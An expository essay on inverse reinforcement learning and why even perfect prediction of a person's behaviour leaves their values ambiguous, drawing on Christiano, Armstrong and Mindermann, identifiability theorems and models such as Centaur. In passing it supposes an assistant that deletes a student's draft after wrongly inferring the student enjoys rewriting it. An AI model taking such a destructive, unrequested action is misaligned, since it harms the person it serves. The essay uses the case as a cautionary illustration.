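# Why Perfect Prediction of Human Behaviour Does Not Determine Human Values

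## Predicting a person and knowing what the person wants

Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers all try to infer what people want from what they do. This requires a candidate goal and an account of how well the person pursues goals. People forget things, misjudge odds and give in to temptation, so their goals alone rarely explain what they do. A machine could therefore predict every action a person takes while being wrong about both the person's goal and how well they pursue it, provided the two errors cancel out. This matters for AI safety because one long-standing proposal is to have AI systems learn what people want by observing them, and then act on what they have learned.

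*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, privately expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Most people would attribute this to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, and assume the student wanted to finish on time. But an observer sees only the early start and the late finish, which also fit a student who estimated the time correctly and did not care much about the deadline. The paper adds stranger explanations: the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later, or enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. The most useful help depends on which explanation is true. An assistant should pad the schedule for a student prone to the planning fallacy, but leave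 it alone for one who does not care about the deadline. An assistant that assumed the student enjoys the long nights might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

Misjudgement is a likely explanation here. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. The average best estimate was 33.9 days and the average thesis took 55.5, leaving out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their own best estimate, and fewer than half met even the date they gave assuming everything would go as badly as it possibly could. Still, Buehler and colleagues could measure misjudgement only because they asked for a prediction and took the answer as sincere. The ambiguity is easy to reproduce when only timing is observed.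 Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, construct two people with thirty days to pay a parking fine, one biased towards the present and one not, whose chances of paying on any given day differ by less than 0.5%.

### Policies, rewards and planners

Stating the problem exactly requires a few terms from the mathematics of sequential decisions. A *state* $s$ describes a situation, such as twelve days left and four pages written. An *action* $a$ is something the person can do there, such as writing or going to bed. A *transition function* $T$ gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, such as how likely a day at the desk is to produce a usable page. These terms describe a world without specifying anyone's goals. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2017) use this setting in *Occam's razor is insufficient to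 infer the preferences of irrational agents* to ask what an observer could conclude about someone, such as the student, whose goals and failings are both unknown.

A *policy*, $\pi$, is a complete rule for what a person does in every situation, given everything the person has observed so far. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pictures it as a lookup table. Each row pairs one possible sequence of observations with what the person would do next. Most rows describe things that never happen. In one row, the student's supervisor moves the deadline. In another, the student hears in the first week that such papers usually take six weeks. In a third, a friend asks whether the deadline really matters, and the student's reply is the action listed. With only ten possible observations a day, twenty days allow $10^{20}$ histories, so nobody could write the table out, but it is still well defined.

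In symbols, the table is a function $\pi : S \to A$ from states to actions. The state can include the person's whole history, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, so the function can represent actions that depend on the past. Perfect prediction of a person means knowing $\pi$, which leaves an observer nothing more to learn by watching.

A *reward function* $R$ represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each state and action, between −1 and 1 in Armstrong and Mindermann's version. This is a simplification. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention natural preferences that no reward function can express. But allowing more complicated preferences would only add candidates, so the simplification makes the observer's task easier.

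What counts is how rewards add up over time. The *expected return* of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ is

$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right],$$

the average total reward from following $\pi$, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ per day, a reward ten days off counts for about 35% of the same reward today. Let $V_R^{*}(s)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can reach. Then *regret* is the shortfall:

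$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s).$$

Regret depends on the reward function as much as on the conduct. In a simplified version of the student's case, there are only two options. An easy pace gives a 30% chance of making the deadline, and a hard pace gives a 90% chance but subtracts 0.2 from the return for lost sleep. If making the deadline is worth 1, then, ignoring discounting, the easy pace has an expected return of 0.3 and the hard pace 0.7, so a student who takes the easy pace has a regret of 0.4. If making the deadline is worth only 0.1, the expected returns are 0.03 for the easy pace and −0.11 for the hard pace. The easy pace is now the better option, so the same month of work has zero regret.

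The remaining term is the link between wanting and doing. A *planner* $p$ is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, $p(R) = \pi$, with all the person's skill, bias and error inside it. A perfectly rational planner turns every reward function into a policy with zero regret. A planner with the planning fallacy might do its sums correctly from inflated chances, say 95% for the easy pace and 99% for the hard one. Give this second planner the reward function on which the deadline is worth 1. The easy pace now seems to return 0.95 and the hard pace 0.79, so the output is the easy pace. The rational planner, given the reward function on which the deadline is worth 0.1, also outputs the easy pace. With subscript 1 for the student who cares and misjudges and 2 for the student who judges well and hardly cares,

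$$p_1(R_1) = \pi = p_2(R_2).$$

Each side of this equation is a *planner-reward pair*, and each accounts completely for what the student does in this two-option world.

### Why anyone wants the reward function

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal. They wanted to use IRL to teach machines skills by example and to find out which reward function a natural system is optimising.

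Someone who only wants a machine to act as a person acts can skip the reward function and copy the policy, which is called imitation learning or behaviour cloning. Armstrong and Mindermann list situations where a copy is not enough. For example, the machine may have to work somewhere new, or do better than the person, since a faithful copy of the student misses deadlines too. According to *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), imitation can do well in the setting where the demonstrations took place, but if the environment responds differently to actions, the machine needs a reward function from which to compute a new policy. Similarly, a driver who has memorised the turns to the airport can't find another way when a bridge closes without knowing the destination. A reward function is also usually shorter than a policy and easier for people to inspect.

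These benefits are sometimes large. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares IRL with its counterpart in economics, reports that Google Maps used IRL on 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The survey's economic example is Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that there is little record of how Danes behave under a lower tax. Economists used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what they want, then used that estimate to predict what they would do under untried taxes.

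How accurate the inferred reward function must be depends on what it is used for. Skalse and Abate observe that for imitation it hardly matters whether the inferred preferences are the person's real ones, so long as they help the machine copy the person's behaviour well. When the aim is to understand what somebody wants, the inferred preferences must be the real ones.

### Noisy rationality

Every IRL method has to assume something about the planner, an assumption Skalse and Abate call the behavioural model. Perfect optimality is the simplest choice and a brittle one, since a single slip by the person would rule out the person's true reward function. The usual repair is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality, on which better actions are exponentially more probable:

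$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a')\big)}.$$

Here $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how reliably the person picks the better action. For the student who values the deadline at 1, the hard pace is worth 0.7 and the easy pace 0.3. At $\beta = 1$ the formula gives the hard pace a probability of about 60%, and at $\beta = 10$ about 98%. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the probability approaches 50%.

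The formula handles random mistakes well but systematic ones badly. Suppose an IRL program uses $\beta = 10$ and the true chances, and observes the student choosing the easy pace. The probability of that choice is about 1.8% if the student values the deadline at 1, and about 80% if the student values it at 0.1. One such choice therefore favours indifference by roughly 45 to 1, whether or not the paper is late, and two under the same conditions favour it by about 2,000 to 1. As these choices accumulate, the program assigns an ever higher probability to the student not caring, even if the real cause is the planning fallacy. Shah and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms, arguing that noisy rationality cannot correct for systematic errors because it includes only random ones.

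The noise can also be interpreted in more than one way. Economists have used a formula of the same form for discrete choices since the 1970s, but Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually interpret it differently. In their version, the person always takes the best action, but what is best depends partly on passing tastes that the analyst cannot see. For a one-off choice, this interpretation gives the same probabilities as one in which the person is prone to small mistakes.

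### Too little data, too little computing power, and something else

Some of the difficulty in the student's case certainly comes from a shortage of evidence. If the student is told at the outset that such papers take six weeks, a student who cared and had misjudged the time should start sooner, and one who never cared should carry on as before. The full policy has a row for that conversation, so it can separate these two accounts. But the new response can also be explained in more than one way. A student who starts sooner might still be indifferent to the deadline and simply dislike being seen to ignore advice. Another test could bear on that, but its outcome would need interpreting too. It is not obvious that even the complete table would leave only one account.

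Much research on IRL addresses the problem of having too little data. For instance, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes how to choose the environments in which to collect expert demonstrations so that fewer are needed, because they are expensive. More demonstrations, or better-chosen ones, solve this problem.

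Other work is limited by computing power. To test a candidate reward function, a program typically has to work out what good behaviour under it would look like, and repeat this for each candidate. Rawat and Rust describe how the computation required grows exponentially as a problem gains variables. Ten variables with a hundred levels each make $10^{20}$ states. Approximations such as neural networks have made much larger problems solvable, and faster hardware also helps.

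Some ambiguity also remains even with unlimited data and computing power. Economists described this problem long before IRL existed. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) split inference about economic behaviour into two steps. The first goes from observations to the probabilities that generated them. The second goes from those probabilities to the quantities in the theory, and Koopmans called it the identification problem. *A general theory of identification* (2020) quotes his description of the subject as "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject". If a traveller steps on a scale holding a suitcase, repeated readings can fix the total weight as precisely as anyone likes, but they never show how much of it is the suitcase. Reward functions can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation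 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study cases where several reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is.

The gap between predicting a person and knowing what the person wants is an identification problem. In Christiano's version, the "easy goal inference problem", the observer has a complete lookup table of the person's behaviour and unlimited computation. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem about the same gap also assumes perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment. Too little data or computing power therefore cannot explain any remaining doubt about what the person wants. The doubt must come from how $p(R) = \pi$ splits the policy $\pi$ into what the person is after, $R$, and how the person goes about getting it, $p$.

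## Why goal inference stays hard with a complete record of behaviour

Christiano arrived at the problem from a plan for building AI systems that he called a particularly promising angle on AI safety. The system observes what its user says and does, infers what the user wants, and tries to improve the world by that standard, asking questions as it goes. Researchers can already build and test simple versions. But the plan treats a person as an imperfect rational agent and depends on extracting the values that the person imperfectly pursues. The easy goal inference problem isolates that step by assuming that everything else is solved.

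Paul Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" assumes unlimited computation and a full lookup table of a person's policy, which lists what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". The answer could be a reward function, a ranking of outcomes or a program that answers questions about the person's preferences, and it can be wrong in the details. Interviewing the person would add no information, because the table already contains every reply. Christiano still judged the problem wide open, and thought it would remain very tough even for a human making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

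Rohin Shah included the essay in a series on value learning. He equates the problem with *ambitious value learning* under infinite data and computing power. Christiano agreed that the two are the same, and explained that "ambitious" means trying to do much better than humans. Shah's summary is that a machine can't reach superhuman performance on inferred preferences without understanding how humans are biased, which seems very hard even with infinite data.

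### From perfect prediction to mimicry

Suppose a machine has the student's complete table and the job of managing the student's next paper. It could look up what the student would do and do the same, but then it would start the draft a month before the deadline and hand it in late. Better prediction can't help, because the prediction is already perfect. Christiano writes that a perfectly accurate model leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Mimicry is valuable when the person is an expert and the machine only has to be cheaper or faster. But Christiano expects many important applications to need better decisions than any available expert can make, and he thinks AI is hardest to control in those cases.

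To do better than the student, the machine has to depart somewhere from the table of the student's behaviour. Starting the paper two weeks sooner, for example, would be an improvement if the student finished late by mistake, but a nuisance if the student never cared about the deadline. So the machine needs a model of the student's mistakes to determine which parts of the student's behaviour to discard and which to keep.

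In planner-reward notation, the machine is meant to keep the student's reward $R$ and replace the student's planner $p$ with a perfectly rational one, $p^{*}$. In the two-option version of the student's case, the student who cares but misjudges, $(p_1, R_1)$, and the one who judges well but hardly cares, $(p_2, R_2)$, both take the easy pace. But $p^{*}(R_1)$ is the hard pace and $p^{*}(R_2)$ is the easy pace, so the machine's advice depends on which pair it adopts. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

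Machine learning normally chooses between models by preferring the more accurate one. Let $D$ be any measure of the mismatch between predicted and actual behaviour. Both pairs reproduce the policy $\pi$ exactly, so

$$D\big(p_1(R_1), \pi\big) = D\big(p_2(R_2), \pi\big) = 0.$$

Accuracy gives a tie whatever $D$ is. More observations can't break the tie either, since the table already contains them all. (Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows how general such ties are.)

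With real, incomplete data, testing predictions helps rule out accounts that misdescribe what the student does. But the accounts that pass every such test predict equally well, and they can still differ on which actions were mistakes.

The hand-written error models Christiano found in IRL research were very simple, such as random noise in an expert's observations, or noisy rationality. He objects that humans "are not rational agents with some noise on top". Their decisions come from a complicated mess of interacting processes, and he doubts that describing how these depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is any easier than describing human behaviour in full. It may be harder in one respect, because a machine can learn to predict behaviour from recordings of what people did, but the recordings don't show which actions were mistakes. Researchers who have since tried to learn error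 models from data have had to add assumptions about people to make up for this.

### Reproductive success as an answer

Another approach would be to ignore what people say about themselves and ask what the human brain is optimising. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer is "something like 'reproductive success'". Evolution selected the processes behind human decisions for their effect on the number of descendants. Reproductive success helps explain hunger, jealousy, ambition and the love of one's children.

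Reproductive fitness would be a terrible goal for a machine. By this standard, someone who uses contraception or spends their savings on a stranger's operation is making a mistake, and a helpful machine would try to correct it. Hardly anyone would accept that as an account of what they want, and Christiano adds that it isn't the answer anyone is looking for. An answer can be principled, and even correctly explain why brains are the way they are, without describing what a person wants. Christiano doesn't expect cognitive science to settle the matter. He thinks enough progress there might produce an answer, but is much more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

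### Why driving is easier than designing a city

Christiano grants that goal inference works in sufficiently narrow domains, where people behave approximately rationally and a simple error model is approximately right. His example is driving from one place to another. Drivers practise for years and find out within the hour whether a route was good. Their remaining errors, such as missed turns, are fairly close to random, so they tend to average out over many trips. The pattern that remains mostly reflects a trade-off between time, distance and comfort, which is roughly what Google Maps estimated. Even if drivers have some systematic bias, such as too much faith in motorways, they lose only a few minutes when a machine treats it as a preference.

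Designing a city has none of these advantages. A council might keep approving houses on a flood plain because residents love the river and accept the risk, because they are bad at imagining a flood that comes once a century, or because the councillors are thinking about the next election. Nobody has built the same city a thousand times, so the errors don't average out, and the consequences arrive decades later, mixed up with those of every other decision. A program that assumes rationality plus noise would infer a preference for building on flood plains and then do so more efficiently. Christiano puts running a company and setting good policies in the same class. He leaves open that IRL in simple domains could become a building block for something larger, but thinks this would take new ideas.

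### Keeping the person's options open

One reader replied to Christiano that a machine needn't resolve every doubt about what a person wants. Where a preference is undefined or very uncertain, the machine could default to maximising the person's agency, roughly their ability to decide and act for themselves, even if this predictably satisfies their preferences less well. In the student's case, the machine would leave the draft alone, mention that similar papers took six weeks, and do nothing irreversible. This would be a decent way to act under most accounts of what the student wants, and far better than deleting the draft because the machine had inferred that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

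But this reply means giving up the ambitious part of the project, which is to improve on human decisions. A machine that hands unclear decisions back to the person gets the person's own decisions, mistakes included, so it performs at about the human level on those matters. It also has to recognise which preferences are unclear. If several accounts fit the behaviour equally well, a great many preferences are unclear, and the machine would have to hand back most decisions.

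A default of preserving agency is hard to apply without a view about which choices are mistakes. The student might ask the machine to lock their phone until the draft is finished, then demand the password on the third evening. Handing it over gives the student more options that night, but undermines a plan they made with a clear head, or perhaps in a passing fit of guilt. The machine has to judge which request was the lapse, a judgement the default was meant to avoid. The default can still limit damage, because a machine can follow it roughly without inferring what the person wants.

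### How well machines now predict people

Christiano cared about this problem because he expected "business as usual" progress in AI to produce fairly good predictions of human behaviour and wanted to know what would still be missing. AI has since made much of the progress he expected in predicting behaviour.

The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, July 2025). They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they had transcribed into plain English. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, with the instructions, what the person saw and which keys the person pressed. In this further training, they trained the model to predict only the person's responses.

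Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back. They measured the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to what people actually did. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a set of specialised psychological models 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the choice the person made. Centaur predicted behaviour better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It could also predict behaviour in some unfamiliar tasks. On a slot-machine game with three options, when none of its training games had three, it scored 0.42 against 0.98 for a specialised model. On logic problems, which were excluded from the training data, it gave people's actual answers a typical probability of only about 19%, against 15% for Llama.

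Some of the remaining error is randomness that no model could remove. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and found that one with 0.6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. The eight models they compared most closely scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on that test, and between 0.788 and 1.033 on eighteen new experiments, where the larger models were clearly better. So prediction may be close to its limit for the experiments in Psych-101, but there is plenty of room for improvement elsewhere.

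Predicting the next choice is also easier than reproducing a whole course of behaviour. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one of two slot machines pays out more often until the odds suddenly swap. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will be right on most turns, but if the same rule plays the game, it never switches. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play using its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all. In similar simulations of another slot-machine task, Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur earned about as much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues found that it did not explore more when it had more turns left, as people tend to. A complete policy would pass these tests because it covers every history, including those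 that the person's own choices create.

Other critics found that Centaur behaves in ways no human would. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that it can recall more digits and respond faster than humans can. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues add that it behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions, and argue that successful prediction doesn't imply successful explanation.

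Christiano's table also describes one person, and individuals have proved harder to predict than groups. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it answer new questions in that person's place. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the average correlation between the participants' answers and those of their "twins" was about 0.20. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers.

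Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had more success with attitudes. In the November 2026 version of their paper, simulations based on surveys and two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans matched 72.8% of people's answers to a standard social survey. Two weeks later, the people matched 79.5% of their own answers. Training a model on other participants' answers raised the simulations' match to 75.2%. But the interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of economic choices with real money at stake. The simulated people remained too rational in those games, as Peng and colleagues also found with their twins. Current models therefore still miss some of the errors that a model of human mistakes would have to describe.

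Training a model to be useful can make this worse. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger collection, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. In almost every comparison, language models were worse at predicting people after the training that turns them into assistants. The average effects were small, but they grew in newer models, even though the models without this training kept getting better. One explanation they offer is that the extra training rewards correct answers and overwrites human heuristics and biases. If so, these models moved away from human behaviour because they were trained towards the developers' idea of a correct answer, which was not derived from that behaviour.

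Even very good predictions in familiar settings may fail in new ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved a limit of this kind for AI agents in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assuming that the agent acts optimally given its beliefs and that observers can see its rewards. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two different sets of beliefs fit all the data but would lead the AI to choose opposite treatments once a second drug changes the patients' blood pressure. Real datasets often lack cases like the second drug, which Christiano's table would include.

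### What the predictions leave out

Psychology experiments usually give participants a goal. The instructions for one slot-machine task in Psych-101, for example, tell them to win the most points. If participants accept that goal, researchers know the reward function and can study how people pursue it. Binz and colleagues did something similar with an experiment in which people chose between two products using expert ratings. They examined choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler model didn't, and arrived at a readable formula, a weighted mix of two rules of thumb, that predicted participants' choices about as well as Centaur did. The formula improves our understanding of how people choose, but it assumes that the participants were trying to pick the better product.

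Centaur can also predict choices without the stated goal. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) deleted the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat those of the specialised models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. That seems too strong in general, because Oh and Gobet found across 27 experiments that hiding the content of what participants saw and the feedback they received destroyed about 76% of what their own models had learned, so those models clearly use information from the task. Still, Oh and Gobet don't regard them as theories of the mind, because they don't explain how a person generates a choice. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) similarly object that Centaur could fit almost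 any data with some statistical regularity, including patterns that serious theories of human cognition rule out.

In one sample problem from Binz and colleagues, a participant can take 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, but the participant takes the certain 3. Perhaps this person dislikes risk, in which case a machine choosing on their behalf should also take the 3 points. Or perhaps they want as many points as possible and gave too much weight to a sure win, in which case the machine should gamble and would gain 0.2 points on average. Centaur predicts the probability that the person takes the 3 points, and that prediction can be exactly right in both cases. The experimenter could show the person the arithmetic and see whether they switch. But a person who switches may have noticed a mistake or may just be going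 along with the experimenter, and telling which requires a model of mistakes.

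## What behaviour reveals when the way a person plans is known

A model of someone's mistakes is a planner. Suppose an observer knows the correct planner $p$ and the person's complete policy $\pi$. The observer then only has to find a reward function $R$ for which $p(R) = \pi$. Most work on IRL starts from these assumptions and, as Skalse and colleagues put it, inverts a model of how the expert plans. This problem is much easier than Christiano's. It still has more than one solution, but researchers know fairly precisely which reward functions remain possible and what further evidence would distinguish them.

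### Indifference and units

In Ng and Russell's original version of IRL, which assumes a perfectly rational planner, a reward function that gives every state the same reward fits any behaviour. Every policy then has the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the one the person followed. Ng and Russell proved that a reward function fits a policy exactly when the function satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Each inequality requires that taking some other action once, then returning to the policy, brings no higher return. A constant reward function satisfies all of them, and infinitely many other functions may too. To pick one, Ng and Russell suggested the function under which the observed actions beat the next-best ones by the widest total margin, with a penalty that favours few non-zero rewards. This method selects one function, but a person's real preferences need not have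 wide margins.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate ambiguity that more evidence can remove from ambiguity that it can't, which they call *representational*. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes what a rational agent does in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore represent the same wants as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This ambiguity is harmless unless someone compares one person's numbers with another's. Amin and Singh also count the constant reward function as representational, because someone who is indifferent to everything might do anything, so no experiment can rule it out. They exclude this case by definition, requiring their method to find the right answer only for agents who want something.

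They call the removable part *experimental*. Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest route to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps another square, $y$, is also mildly rewarding and the agent passes through it when this adds no steps. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. In one rearranged maze, the agent's choices show that it prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least eleven steps away and $y$ is at most four.

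An observer who could build any environment would need few of them to measure how much an agent values each state. Amin and Singh's procedure starts by comparing states in pairs to find the agent's best and worst. Then, in each remaining state, the agent can stay or take a gamble between the best state and the worst. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is roughly indifferent, and those odds place the state on a scale from 0 to 1. Because one environment can test many states at once, about thirty environments are enough to measure a thousand states to within 0.001.

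Amin and Singh concede that nobody has this much control over an agent's surroundings. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh study a more practical arrangement, in which a machine performs a series of tasks for a person and receives a demonstration each time it surprises them. Inferring values from gambles also requires the right model of how the person plans. Someone who gives too much weight to certainty will turn down gambles that a rational agent would accept, and the procedure will then overestimate how much they value their current state.

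### Wanting the result or liking the work

If a person is noisily rational, their choices can rule out a constant reward function. Equal rewards would make every option equally likely, so a student who works on nine evenings out of ten can't be indifferent. How often a person chooses the worse option also shows how much better the other one is for them, which fixes the units of reward once $\beta$ is known. A less trivial ambiguity in the reward function still remains.

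Suppose each evening the student either works, which puts the paper on track for the next day, or rests, which leaves it behind. The student gets a reward of 0.5 for each day the paper is on track and −0.2 for each evening of work. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an evening's work reduces the reward by 0.2 now and adds a discounted reward of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ for the next day. Working is therefore worth 0.25 more than resting, whether or not the paper is on track today. At $\beta = 10$, the student works on about 92% of evenings.

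Another student might not care whether the paper is on track but enjoy writing, with a reward of 0.25 for each evening of work. For this student too, working is worth 0.25 more than resting, so they also work on 92% of evenings. Both students have the same planner and differ only in what they want.

These reward functions belong to a family that anyone can generate with a recipe known as *potential shaping*. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and define a new reward function

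$$R_\Phi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

At each step, the person receives the discounted potential of the next state and gives back the potential of the current one. Over a whole course of events, these payments cancel except for the first:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The expected return from a state $s$ therefore falls by exactly $\Phi(s)$ under every policy, and $Q^{*}(s,a)$ falls by $\Phi(s)$ for every action. In the formula for noisy rationality, the change appears as a common factor above and below the line, and drops out:

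$$\frac{e^{\beta (Q^{*}(s,a) - \Phi(s))}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta (Q^{*}(s,a') - \Phi(s))}} = \frac{e^{\beta Q^{*}(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^{*}(s,a')}}.$$

In the student example, being on track has a potential of 0.5 and being behind has a potential of 0. This adds 0.45 to the reward for working and removes the reward for being on track, which turns the first student's rewards into the second's. A smaller potential for being on track gives rewards between the two. The last column of the table shows the chance that each student works after a co-author joins who keeps the paper on track whatever the student does.

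| Potential of being on track | Reward for an evening's work | Reward for a day on track | Chance of working | Chance of working with the co-author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 92% | 12% |
| 0.22 | 0 | 0.28 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 92% | 92% |

Which row is true makes no practical difference until the co-author arrives. Potential shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and the regret of every other policy stays the same. A machine that advised all three students to work every evening would be right. This ambiguity is milder than the one between a student who misjudges the deadline and a student who hardly cares about it, because the best advice for those two differed even when the consequences of their actions stayed the same. Potential shaping becomes a problem when a machine could help by changing those consequences,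 such as by taking over some of the writing.

### How much the policy leaves open

If the observer knows the transition function, the discount factor and the noise level, potential shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left: two reward functions give the same choice probabilities exactly when one is a potential-shaped version of the other. Magnac and Thesmar established this in economics in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch gave the corresponding result in machine learning in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

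The economists' version concerns *dynamic discrete choice*, a class of models in which people repeatedly choose among a few options with lasting consequences, such as when to retire. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the standard forms of the two theories are the same model under different names. Both differ slightly from the formula used so far, because in them the person plans ahead knowing that later choices will also be partly random. This difference does not change the student's numbers.

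Cao and colleagues explain the size of the ambiguity by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy contains only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so $n$ unknowns remain. In the student's case there are four rewards and two independent choice probabilities, which leaves two unknowns. One is harmless, since giving both states the same potential shifts every reward by the same amount. The other is the trade-off in the table between wanting the result and liking the work.

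Cao and colleagues also prove that, whatever values an observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function matches both those values and the policy. If every state has a value of zero, the matching reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability, divided by $\beta$. Rawat and Rust warn that this reward function fits any behaviour perfectly but is usually wrong. For the student, it is the last row of the table minus a constant. Under this reward function, whatever a person does often is something they like doing for its own sake. According to Cao and colleagues, many IRL methods tacitly assume that the person gives no thought to the future, which leads to the same result.

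### Watching the same person somewhere else

Once the co-author joins, tonight's choice no longer affects tomorrow, so the student chooses between work and rest on their immediate rewards alone. This removes the remaining ambiguity about the student's rewards. If the student now works on 12% of evenings, then by the formula work is 0.2 less rewarding than rest. Working had an advantage of 0.25 before the co-author joined, so the effect of working on the next day must have been worth 0.45. Dividing by the discount factor gives 0.5 for a day on track, as in the first row.

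Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, the policies from two environments determine the reward function up to an added constant, provided that the reward function is the same in both and the environments differ enough in their dynamics or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple description of when this fails. It fails when shaping the true reward function with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same wrong reward function.

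A small difference in behaviour is hard to detect in practice. Suppose the co-author rescues the paper on only 1% of the evenings when the student rests. The student who wants the result then works on 92.1% of evenings, and the one who likes the work on 92.4%. The theorem still applies, but an observer would need tens of thousands of evenings to tell these students apart with any confidence.

In theory, changing the discount factor would also tell the two students apart. At $\gamma = 0.4$, the student who wants the result works only half the time, while the one who enjoys writing carries on as before. But an observer can't change how much somebody cares about the future. Comparing a patient person with an impatient one requires assuming that both want the same things, and there is usually no reason to believe that.

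A fixed end date can sometimes replace the second environment. If nothing after the last evening matters, the student who wants the result gains nothing later by working that evening and works with a probability of 12%, while the student who likes the work still does so with a probability of 92%. Cao and colleagues prove this more generally, provided that the reward function stays the same throughout and the observer already knows what the final state is worth to the person. For a student with a real paper due, that value includes how much the student cares about making the deadline, which is what the observer wanted to find out.

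### Assumptions in place of experiments

Economists can rarely change people's circumstances to see how they respond, so they often rely on an assumption instead. Usually, they assume they know the reward of one action, called the *anchor action*, in every state. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor action is replacement, and the researcher specifies its cost in advance. Given the anchor action's rewards, the policy determines all the other rewards.

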